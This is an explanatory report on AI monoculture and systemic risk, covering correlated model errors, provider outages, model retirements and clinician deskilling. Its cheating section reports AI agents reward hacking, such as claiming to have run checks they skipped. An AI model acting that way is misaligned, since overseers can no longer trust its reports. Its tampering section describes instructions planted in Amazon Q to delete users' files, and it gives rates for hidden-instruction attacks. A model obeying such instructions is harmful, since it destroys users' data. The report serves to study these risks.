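Monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model or on very similar ones. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled this mathematically in 2021. Suppose an algorithm ranks job applicants slightly better than any single recruiter can, so each firm has a reason to adopt it. Once every firm uses it, a good applicant whom the algorithm underrates no longer meets a recruiter who would have rated them higher. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the result, a scoring rule that looks best to each firm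 can leave everyone worse off overall than less precise but independent judgements would.

In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues asked whether a fault shared by several AI systems would harm the same person each time. They proposed that systems built from the same components, such as one foundation model or one set of training data, tend to produce the same outcomes for the same individuals.

Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse one applicant in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five wrongly refuse the same person is one in 100,000 (0.1⁵). If they share a model, it is one in ten. The total number of wrong refusals is the same either way, but with a shared model they all fall on the same people, who can't get a loan from any of the five. Similarly, a patient with unusual symptoms could get the same wrong diagnosis twice if the clinic they went to for a second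 opinion used the same AI as the first.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Using different models should help, as long as they fail on different questions. Engineers once tried a similar approach with ordinary software, having separate teams write the same program in the hope that one version would catch another's faults. In a well-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that separately written programs can fail together, and *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) applies this result to AI.

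*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It covered more than 350 models, using their answers from two public leaderboards. On the smaller leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time. Random guesses would have matched a third of the time, because each question had three wrong answers. On the larger one, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses.

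Pairs of models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, matched more often. Pairs of more accurate models also matched more often, even when their companies and designs differed. A Google model and a model from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly mentioned a connection. A buyer may therefore be unable to tell whether two products are really different.

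Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. When 20 firms used a mixture of models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% would have got none. If they had all used the same model, 75% would have got none, because every firm would have picked the same quarter.

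Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. In a second simulation, where each firm hired one person, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when firms shared a model, because the highest-rated applicants had several offers to choose from. The firms did best with the newest models, which were more accurate but also more alike.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*) have since questioned how much such agreement proves, although Garg helped write the study by Kim and colleagues and Raghavan helped write the 2021 paper. Two students who have never met will both tend to get easy questions right and hard ones wrong, and models may agree for the same reason. Jo and colleagues reanalysed data from the same leaderboards using a method from exam research that estimates each question's difficulty. Much of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs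 it became slightly negative.

But the method has to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot that all the models share looks like difficulty. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 40 very similar programs that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The programs seemed unrelated when compared only with each other, but the correlation appeared once the comparison included other kinds of program. The researchers could not say which explanation was right for the language models.

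When two models give a patient the same wrong answer, the harm is the same whether the models share a blind spot or the question is hard. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. A differently trained model or a human expert could catch an error that comes from a shared blind spot, but they may also get the answer wrong if the question is hard for everyone.

### What a second opinion is worth

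Suppose two models each err with probability *p*. Statisticians describe how far their errors coincide with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together:

*r = (P(both err) − p²) / (p(1 − p))*

Here *p²* is the chance that both err if their errors are unrelated. Rearranging gives the chance that both err in general:

*P(both err) = p² + r·p(1 − p)*

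For models that are each wrong 10% of the time, the results are as follows.

| Correlation | Both models are wrong | The second is wrong when the first is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second model is also wrong in more than half of the cases where the first is wrong. The doctor may still notice a problem if the two wrong answers differ. If the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, as on the smaller leaderboard, the models would agree on a wrong answer in 3.3% of all cases (60% of the 5.5% in which both are wrong).

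Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured *r* for three recent models from different companies: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model judged which of two responses was better for each of 400 prompts. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. The formula gives a similar ratio. With *p* at 8%, two models would both err 4.8% of the time instead of 0.64%, or about 7.4 times as often.

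A majority vote among the three models was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one model alone. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time.

Adjusting for difficulty made almost no difference to the correlation on these prompts, which counts against the idea that hard questions explain all of it. But Hossain and colleagues estimated difficulty from much weaker models, so they may have missed what strong models find hard. Some of the reference answers could also be wrong, in which case every model that answers correctly is marked wrong. When models are wrong only 8% of the time, a few such cases can raise the correlation considerably.

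Using models from different companies didn't do much to prevent shared errors in this test. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 between Google's own models. Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one lowered the correlation to 0.07. A hospital might therefore get a more independent check from a weaker model, but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, so most of the disagreements would be false alarms.

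With more than two models, the correlation between pairs isn't enough to work out how often they all fail. Three models could each be wrong on half the questions, with no correlation between any two, and all be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none, depending on which questions the third model gets wrong. Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that 67 models from 21 providers were all wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. The estimate based on correlations between pairs was about 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and an error in the answer key would count as a failure by all 67 models.

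Other studies point in different directions:

- **Forecasts.** *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. This overstates the problem, because the study measured each error as the forecast minus the actual outcome, which is the same for all three. Models that answered "50%" to every question would have a correlation of 1.
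- **Drifting responses.** *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. It measured drift in the responses rather than factual errors.
- **Computer code.** In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), stronger models had more distinctive patterns of failure than weaker ones, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found for multiple-choice questions.

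How much the models' errors overlap depends on the task, so a hospital that wants to use one model to check another would have to measure that overlap on its own cases.

### A wrong medical answer

Suppose a model has learned an outdated rule about combining warfarin with a certain antibiotic. A doctor who followed this rule would endanger only their own patients. The model could repeat it to thousands of doctors through several apps, and a pharmacist who checked the advice with another app built on the same model would probably get the same wrong answer.

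A provider could cause such a fault while trying to improve something else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes an experiment in which researchers retrained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests hardly changed, so a clinic that relied on those scores would not have noticed the problem.

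Sharing a model can expose many users to a fault at once without increasing the average number affected. If 1,000 clinics each had their own system, with a 1% chance of a serious fault, about ten clinics would have one. If they all shared one system with the same 1% chance, usually no clinic would have a fault, but 1% of the time all 1,000 would. The average is ten in both cases. An insurer can pay ten claims out of the other clinics' premiums, but not 1,000 claims at once. For this reason, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to consider excluding risks they can't yet insure, such as losses caused by the failure of a model provider.

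### A tampered component

In July 2025, an attacker inserted instructions into an official release of Amazon Q, an AI tool that helps programmers write code. The instructions told the tool to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon replaced the release and said that the attack had not affected any customers' resources. The instructions were in the software around the model, which users received as an ordinary update, so the attacker didn't need to touch the model itself.

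*SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), lists many parts of an AI system that an attacker could change, including training data, trained models, software libraries, cloud services and update channels. Tampering with one of them can affect otherwise unrelated organisations.

Thapa and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary grid operator whose AI assistant consults manuals and suppliers' notices. An attacker alters one of these sources. During an emergency, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching step that looks like normal procedure, and an employee who is short of time and overloaded with alarms accepts it. Other utilities' assistants could make the same recommendation if they used the same source.

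Tampering can also affect organisations that don't use AI. In a 2025 survey cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 51% of professional software developers used AI tools every day. A compromised coding tool could introduce a weakness into a billing or laboratory program, and the hospital that bought the program might not know that AI was involved.

An attacker, unlike an accidental error, can choose the target and the time. A component with many users is worth more effort to attack, and the attacker can leave it working normally until the damage would be greatest. So the 1% in the clinic example might rise once all the clinics shared a system.

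### Cheating on tasks

AI agents sometimes find a way to pass a test without doing the task, a faulty habit that researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent reviewing outage requests for a power grid might report that it had run a check when it hadn't. The security startup Gray Swan explains that models often learn this in training, when they get a reward for passing a check whether or not they did the work.

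In December 2026, Gray Swan published cheating rates for leading models across 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Even the low rates aren't negligible. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan warns that agents meet such opportunities many times a day. With 20 opportunities a day, a model that cheated 4.1% of the time would cheat at least once on 57% of days, and one that cheated 0.8% of the time on 15% of days. (This assumes that everyday work is as tempting as the test scenarios, which it may not be.)

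The exact rates depend on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* describes CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an 11% chance of cheating, compared with 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek and 78% for Grok. Both tests found very large differences between companies.

Those differences suggest that cheating is a weaker example of monoculture than factual error. Models from different companies may share misconceptions, but their rates of cheating differ widely, so a customer can avoid much of the problem by choosing a model that cheats less. Still, every product built on the same model shares its tendency to cheat, unless the product's maker adds safeguards.

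The seven models that cheated least in Gray Swan's test all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. A government that moved some of its agencies to other companies' models to diversify might therefore get more cheating overall.

The best choice of model also depends on the risk. Gray Swan measured how often attackers could take control of a model with instructions hidden in the material it was processing. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. iAfrica reports that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate, so a utility that adopts one to avoid depending on a provider may need to add more protection of its own.

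### Common cause or cascade?

In a cascade, unlike a common-cause failure, one system's failure causes others to fail. The grid event of July 2026 included both. Similar settings caused the first data centres to disconnect, and the rise in voltage that followed disconnected more.

In a common-cause failure, a shared fault causes many failures directly. For example, 500 clinics might give the wrong advice about warfarin because they use the same model, without any clinic having harmed another. In a cascade, one failure causes the next. An AI system might underestimate tomorrow's demand for electricity, leaving the grid short of power and stopping a water company's pumps. This could happen even if the water company used no AI.

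The remedies differ too. Clinics can reduce common-cause failures by using models with different weaknesses. That wouldn't protect the water company, which needs a way to keep its pumps running when the forecast is wrong, such as reserve power stations or its own generator. Some measures against one type of failure can make the other more likely. For instance, if every utility installed the same safety software to stop cascades, they would all share its faults.

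Bengio and colleagues claim that a small number of models support applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, affecting billions of users. They say a single weakness could harm several sectors at once, and that separately developed models may share weaknesses because they have come to process information in similar ways.

The evidence is stronger for some parts of this claim than for others. The market shares support the point about dependence on a few models, although they are weak evidence of how important each use is. The studies of correlated errors support the point about similar weaknesses, subject to Jo and colleagues' reservations. Bengio and colleagues cite other research to support the point about harm in several sectors at once, but they describe no actual case. Their chart shows that 64.5% of notable AI models in 2024 were developed in the United States, but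 it doesn't show how many hospitals or banks rely on each model.

They also write that faults can "propagate", a word that could describe either type of failure. A fault in a shared model reaches all its applications because they run the same model. That doesn't show that one application's failure would cause another to fail. Writing about much larger disasters, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence of a possible failure doesn't show that the failure will spread. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged that there was little research on predicting or preventing single points of failure in AI.

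### Fixing everyone's model at once

Faults can be easier to fix when clinics share a model, an advantage that warnings about monoculture tend to leave out. If a provider corrects a faulty rule about warfarin, every clinic that uses the model through the provider's service can have the correction the same day. If 1,000 clinics had their own systems, somebody would have to find and repair each fault separately, and small clinics might never do so.

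The total harm from a fault depends on how many people it reaches and how long it lasts. A fault that affects 1,000 clinics for two days adds up to 2,000 clinic-days of bad advice. Separate faults that go unnoticed for a year in ten clinics add up to 3,650. In that case the shared model is safer, but if its fault lasted a month, the total would be 30,000.

Not every shared model can be fixed this way. The maker of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Bengio and colleagues point out that repairs after release can disrupt the work of people who rely on a model, even when the provider runs it. A change that fixes one answer could also make others worse, and it would reach all the clinics just as quickly.

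Above all, a shared fault may be hard to notice. Health officials often find problems by comparing hospitals, and a hospital with an unusually high number of bleeding patients would stand out if its neighbours used different systems. If they all used the same model, they might all have too many bleeding patients, and none would look unusual.

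## What happens when a provider goes down or withdraws access?

An outage is easier to notice than a shared fault in a model, because all the service's users stop getting answers. AI services fail often, but usually for minutes or hours. Reports of serious harm from these outages in hospitals, schools or laboratories are hard to find. Access can also end because a company retires a model, a government bans a supplier or an attack destroys a data centre. Those losses can last much longer, though some come with months of notice.

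### How often do AI services fail?

The most quoted figures come from Ookla, the company behind Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) describes its study of 3.72 million reports from US users between January 2025 and mid-April 2026. The reports covered four AI services (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot) and two cloud services, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure. Ookla counted a major disruption day for a service when it received more than ten times its median daily number of reports. The AI services had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

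This doesn't mean Claude was 20 times less reliable than ChatGPT. nocode.tech's *User-reported AI disruptions surged 85% in a year* (2026) explains that Ookla calculated each median over the whole period, and that Claude had hardly any reports at the start. Suppose a service gets 20 reports a day for most of the period, which puts the threshold at 200. If it later has eleven times as many users, who are as likely to report a problem as before, it will get 220 reports on an ordinary day, and every ordinary day will count as a major disruption. Claude averaged 2,830 reports a day in March 2026, three times as many as in February, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026).

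The number of user reports also doesn't show how long an outage lasted. On 3 September 2026, US reports peaked at more than 35,000 for ChatGPT and about 1,400 for Claude, according to Notebookcheck. Yet Claude had problems for almost three hours, while ChatGPT's initial fault lasted 34 minutes.

Providers publish their own figures for how much of the time their services are available. In September, Notebookcheck found that OpenAI listed ChatGPT as available 99.64% of the time over 90 days, and Anthropic listed Claude's website at 99.4%, which amount to about 8 and 13 hours of lost service. Availability can differ for the API, the connection that other companies' software uses to reach a model. OpenAI's APIs were available 99.94% of the time. Claude's API was available about 99.05% of the time in the 90 days to late April, a loss of some 20 hours. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve,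 availability lags behind* (2026) describes that level of availability as substandard for business software.

These percentages also evidently leave out some partial failures. OpenAI listed Codex, its current coding tool, at 100%, although it had reported errors in Codex in both July and September.

A service's reliability depends on how long its outages last as well as how often they occur. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues) compared eight services from three providers and found that ChatGPT failed less often than Claude but took longer to recover. A clinic can wait out several short outages, but a long one may force it to rearrange its schedule.

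### How an outage spreads

An AI service works only when every layer beneath it works. If the cloud is available 99.9% of the time and the provider's own software 99.5%, and their failures are unrelated, the service works 99.4% of the time (0.999 × 0.995). Luke Kehoe, Ookla's lead analyst, therefore calls AI "a deeper single point of failure than cloud alone". In October 2025, a fault in the system that AWS computers used to look up a database's address led to more than 315,000 reports of problems in the US, some of them about AI services that ran on AWS.

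OpenAI (2026) traced an outage on 23 July 2026 to one of its infrastructure suppliers. Network maintenance went wrong at 7:44 a.m. Pacific time and disrupted traffic in and out of one region. Services had begun to recover by 11:16, but then the supplier's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic, disrupted the network again. Services did not fully recover until 2:26 p.m., nearly seven hours after the first fault.

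Users can slow a recovery without meaning to. On 3 February, OpenAI changed a setting and introduced an unexpected type of data, which stopped people from logging in. OpenAI later explained that repeated attempts to connect had then added to the load on other systems. Most regions recovered in 51 minutes, but full recovery took almost three hours.

### Three services in one morning

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok went down together on 3 September 2026. AI outages are common, but these three rarely fail at the same time, Walker noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026). Grok belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI. The times below come from the companies' status pages and statements, as reported in ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* (2026), Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Engadget's *SpaceXAI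 apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:23 a.m. | Errors begin on several Claude models |
| 6:30 | Grok fails on the web, on phones and on the social network X |
| 7:43 | A routing error at OpenAI keeps some users out of ChatGPT and Codex |
| 8:17 | OpenAI applies a fix, but a second period of errors follows |
| 9:15 to 9:55 | OpenAI reports that ChatGPT and Codex are working again (accounts of the exact time differ) |
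| 9:16 | Claude recovers |
| 10:05 | SpaceXAI reports that Grok is working again |

Downdetector received more than 340,000 reports worldwide during a ChatGPT outage, the most for ChatGPT in over a year, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. The coding tool Cursor also had problems. It uses models from several companies, but two of those models, Claude and Grok, were failing at the same time.

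It's less clear that Google's Gemini failed. Some users reported errors, and Google acknowledged a fault with newly created developer keys, but it never confirmed a general outage. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) lists a Gemini outage among those the companies confirmed.

### Did the outages share a cause?

Claude and Grok may have failed because they used the same data centre. SpaceXAI attributed Grok's failure to an outage at its "Memphis compute center" and apologised to "impacted compute partners", which it didn't name. In May, Anthropic had agreed to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. Claude also returned messages that its servers were overloaded, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). We would expect such messages if Anthropic had suddenly lost some of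 its computers.

Anthropic said only that it had an "infrastructure issue". The partners mentioned in the apology could have been other companies, since Google also rents computing from SpaceX. According to the status pages, Claude's errors started seven minutes before Grok's. This is weak evidence against a shared cause, because those times depend on when each company's monitoring detected the problem.

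These two outages seem unlikely to have coincided by chance. Even if Claude had a serious outage every other day, the chance of one starting within seven minutes before or after Grok's would be about 0.5% (14 minutes out of 2,880).

ChatGPT's failure began 80 minutes after Claude's, and OpenAI attributed it to a routing error, so it needs a different explanation. Some users on X suggested that people who couldn't reach Claude or Grok had overwhelmed ChatGPT. People do switch services during outages, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI ChatGPT Down?* describes increased activity at Claude, Gemini and Copilot during an earlier ChatGPT failure. A surge of new users might have exposed a weakness in OpenAI's routing, but OpenAI didn't mention a surge.

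ChatGPT's outage that morning could easily have been a coincidence. At the availability the two companies published, unrelated faults would take ChatGPT and Claude down together for an average of 2.8 minutes in 90 days. If each overlap lasted 34 minutes, one would happen about every three years, which is rare but not rare enough to need a special explanation.

Most plausibly, then, the Memphis outage affected both Grok and Claude, and ChatGPT failed separately, perhaps under extra load. But no common cause has been confirmed. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud reported no faults that day, and the network company Cloudflare said its services were working normally. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found nothing in the status pages to establish a shared cloud or network failure. OpenAI later published a write-up of its own incident.

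A hospital that pays for Claude and keeps Grok as a substitute could lose both if one building in Memphis fails, and neither company's contract has to mention the other. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that businesses can't judge how likely such a failure is to recur unless providers explain what happened.

### What happened to the people who rely on AI?

The outages began at 9:23 a.m. in New York (2:23 p.m. in London), so they interrupted the working day on both sides of the Atlantic. News coverage describes people who couldn't log in or finish their work, but doesn't mention injured patients, cancelled exams or ruined experiments.

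The University of Iowa provides a little direct evidence from another outage, or possibly the same one, in which Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all had problems. The university told staff and students that it had not observed any direct effect on campus users, and advised them to try again in a few moments or use other tools for critical tasks.

A lack of reports is weak evidence, because few institutions record what their staff do when a chatbot fails. A doctor who made a worse decision without AI advice might never know it. Still, the lack of reports fits the earlier estimates for medicine and education, in which losing a chatbot for a few hours mostly slows people down. The outages were too short to show what happens after a day or a month without access.

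### The outages of November 2026

More serious failures followed two months later, though AI provider outages did not cause them. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years.

Many people suspected that AI had caused the outages. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft said AI hadn't caused its failure, but AI may have contributed indirectly to at least one other outage. Organisations are hurrying to repair software flaws that AI has found, and the rush can cause new faults. The US director of national intelligence attributed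 the NSA outage to such repairs.

An organisation can therefore suffer from AI's effects on software even if it doesn't use AI. No chatbot outage has yet caused disruption comparable to the grounding of flights, which also shows how much worse an outage can be when a whole industry has organised its work around one network.

### When a model changes or runs out

Providers regularly retire old models because running many versions takes up computing capacity. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5. Users complained, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. When it removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, it gave about two weeks' notice. In 2023, researchers who used the older Codex model got only three days' notice.

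Users of a retired model can normally move to its successor, which may well be more capable. But a hospital that spent months testing one model's discharge letters can't assume the next one will make the same mistakes or follow the same instructions. It may have to repeat the tests, and two weeks leaves little time for that.

A model can also get worse while the service appears to work. In early August 2025, users began to complain about Claude's answers. Anthropic wrote in *A postmortem of three recent issues* that it at first struggled to distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August and found three separate infrastructure bugs. Anthropic said it never deliberately reduces quality because of demand. As with a wrong demand forecast on the grid, weeks of slightly worse answers could harm a clinic more than a three-hour outage.

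Usage limits can cut people off too. On 6 March 2026, a fault made Codex count customers' usage too quickly, so they reached their limits early. The fault lasted six and a half hours, according to IsDown's *Issues with Increased Codex Usage Rate* (2026). Providers also tighten limits on purpose, as OpenAI did in its new agreement with UC Davis. A deliberate limit can last until the contract ends, and it affects the heaviest users first. They may be able to buy more usage or switch to another provider, if their employer allows it.

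### Orders, disputes and leases

A government can cut off its own agencies from an AI provider, as happened in the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Anthropic challenged the government's measures in court.

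The Pentagon was still using Claude when the order came. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that the US military used AI for real-time targeting in its operations in Iran, and cites a Washington Post article from 4 March that called Claude central to the campaign. The Pentagon had decided to leave Anthropic, but apparently couldn't or didn't want to do so in the middle of a war. The dispute still mattered to Anthropic in October. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists the Pentagon among the risks that the company described to investors that month.

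The federal government also runs hospitals for veterans and funds the national laboratories. A similar order could make their staff give up a model that works well, for reasons unrelated to medicine or science. Other companies sell comparable models, but before switching, a laboratory might have to approve a new supplier, move its data and test its software again.

Commercial decisions can end access with less warning, as OpenEvidence's users in Europe found in April. Companies can also have disputes that their customers know nothing about. According to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, but either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Musk has said SpaceX might need to take the capacity back if computing became extremely scarce, according to ifeng's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026).

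The arrangement has since grown. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers all the capacity. If Anthropic lost this capacity, customers would be more likely to see slower answers, tighter limits or higher prices than a complete shutdown of Claude, because Anthropic also rents computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those companies sell their own AI models, however, and Anthropic warns investors that they could favour those models when they allocate computing.

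### Attacks on data centres

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Improve the News' *Claude AI suffers major outage amid popularity surge* (2026) reports that objects hit one facility and started a fire, which led to a complete power shutdown. The damage interrupted AWS customers' rented computers and network services.

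Claude had a major outage around the same time, and some commentators blamed the strike. Claude's sudden popularity could also explain the outage, and the timing alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Losing one building doesn't have to cut off users worldwide if the provider has spare capacity elsewhere.

Local customers are in a more difficult position. Amazon advised them to move their work to data centres elsewhere, but a hospital may not be allowed to send patients' records abroad. Estonia similarly requires pupils' AI data to stay in Europe. Physical damage also takes longer to repair than a faulty setting, because workers must make the building safe and then replace equipment that may be scarce.

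### Could a provider run out of money?

No leading model provider has gone bankrupt, but smaller AI companies have failed. The Los Angeles school district introduced Ed, a chatbot from the startup AllHere, in March 2024. About three months later, AllHere furloughed most of its staff because of financial trouble, and the district switched off the chatbot.

The larger companies have made enormous financial commitments. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October to sell shares to the public. According to the summary of the filing's warnings in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, most of the company's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its computing costs are fixed. If growth were slower than expected, Anthropic could run short of cash and might default on its financing agreements.

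Anthropic's filing reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* attributes to an accounting rule. The company's value had risen, so it had to revalue notes that investors could convert into shares. It took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in those six months and had $131 billion available, so the danger is less immediate than the loss suggests. Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, or about 12 years of sales at the third quarter's revenue of $16.8 billion. Because the commitments extend over many years and revenue is growing quickly, they look dangerous only if growth stops.

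Several companies could also get into financial trouble at once. In November 2026, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. According to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a cloud company invests in an AI company that then uses the money to rent the cloud company's computers. If the AI company gets into difficulty, the cloud company can lose both its investment and a customer. The Bank didn't predict that any particular provider would fail.

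Even bankruptcy might not stop the service. A bankrupt company often keeps operating while a court supervises its debts, and a popular model would probably attract a buyer. The buyer could still raise prices, end free access or drop customers that bring in little money, such as schools.

### How the losses compare

Only the cases with a date in the first column have happened. The entries for the other two are estimates.

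| Loss | Warning | Duration | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage (3 September 2026) | None | About three hours | Another provider, unless it fails too |
| Retired model (GPT-4o, February 2026) | Two weeks | Permanent | A newer model, after testing |
| Usage limit reached early (Codex, March 2026) | None | Six and a half hours | Another coding tool |
| Government order (Anthropic, February 2026) | Up to six months | Until a court or the government reverses it | Another approved provider |
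| Attack on a data centre (Gulf, March 2026) | None | Probably weeks or longer for badly damaged sites | Data centres elsewhere, if the law allows |
| End of a computing lease | 90 days under the SpaceX agreements | Permanent | Other data centres with room |
| Provider's bankruptcy | Possibly months of visible trouble | Permanent, unless a buyer continues the service | Other providers with room |

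Advance notice helps only the customers who receive it. Anthropic would get 90 days' notice if SpaceX ended its lease, but the maker of a medical app built on Claude and a hospital that used the app might never learn of it.

Whether a substitute is available also depends on how many customers need it at once. One clinic can switch from Claude to ChatGPT in minutes. But if a provider that handled 30% of all AI requests closed permanently, the remaining companies would have to handle 43% more requests (30 ÷ 70). They probably could not add that much computing capacity within weeks, so they would have to limit use or raise prices. A hospital's planned substitute could then be working but unable to take new customers.

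## Can people still do the work when the AI is gone?

If no other AI system is available, people have to do the work themselves, and they may no longer be good at it. There is little evidence that people have already lost skills because of AI. In one study, experienced doctors found fewer bowel growths after they began using AI, but two other studies found no such loss. There is stronger evidence that people can learn less when AI gives them the answers, and that they accept its mistakes.

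Two common safety measures assume that people can do the task unaided. One is fallback, where staff take over when the AI fails. The other is checking, where a person approves or corrects the AI's output, as California's grid reviewers do each morning. A radiologist who could no longer read a mammogram alone couldn't take over from the AI and probably wouldn't notice a tumour it had missed.

AI can weaken these safeguards in three ways. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through disuse. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* (Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from "never-skilling", in which trainees start using AI so early that they never acquire the ability. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a wrong output while the AI is running, and it can affect people whose skills are intact.

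### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of quality is the share of patients in whom a doctor finds at least one adenoma, because doctors with a higher share tend to prevent more cancers. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction,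 when doctors were getting used to the system.

The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those patients. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

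The main objection is that the patients may have changed. The study didn't randomly assign them to the earlier or later period, and Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres then took more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, argues that the statistical adjustment probably didn't remove every difference between the two groups. She also notes that the study didn't record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find.

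Chance may also explain part of the fall. The fall was largest at the two centres that started with the highest rates, and more ordinary months tend to follow unusually good ones. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

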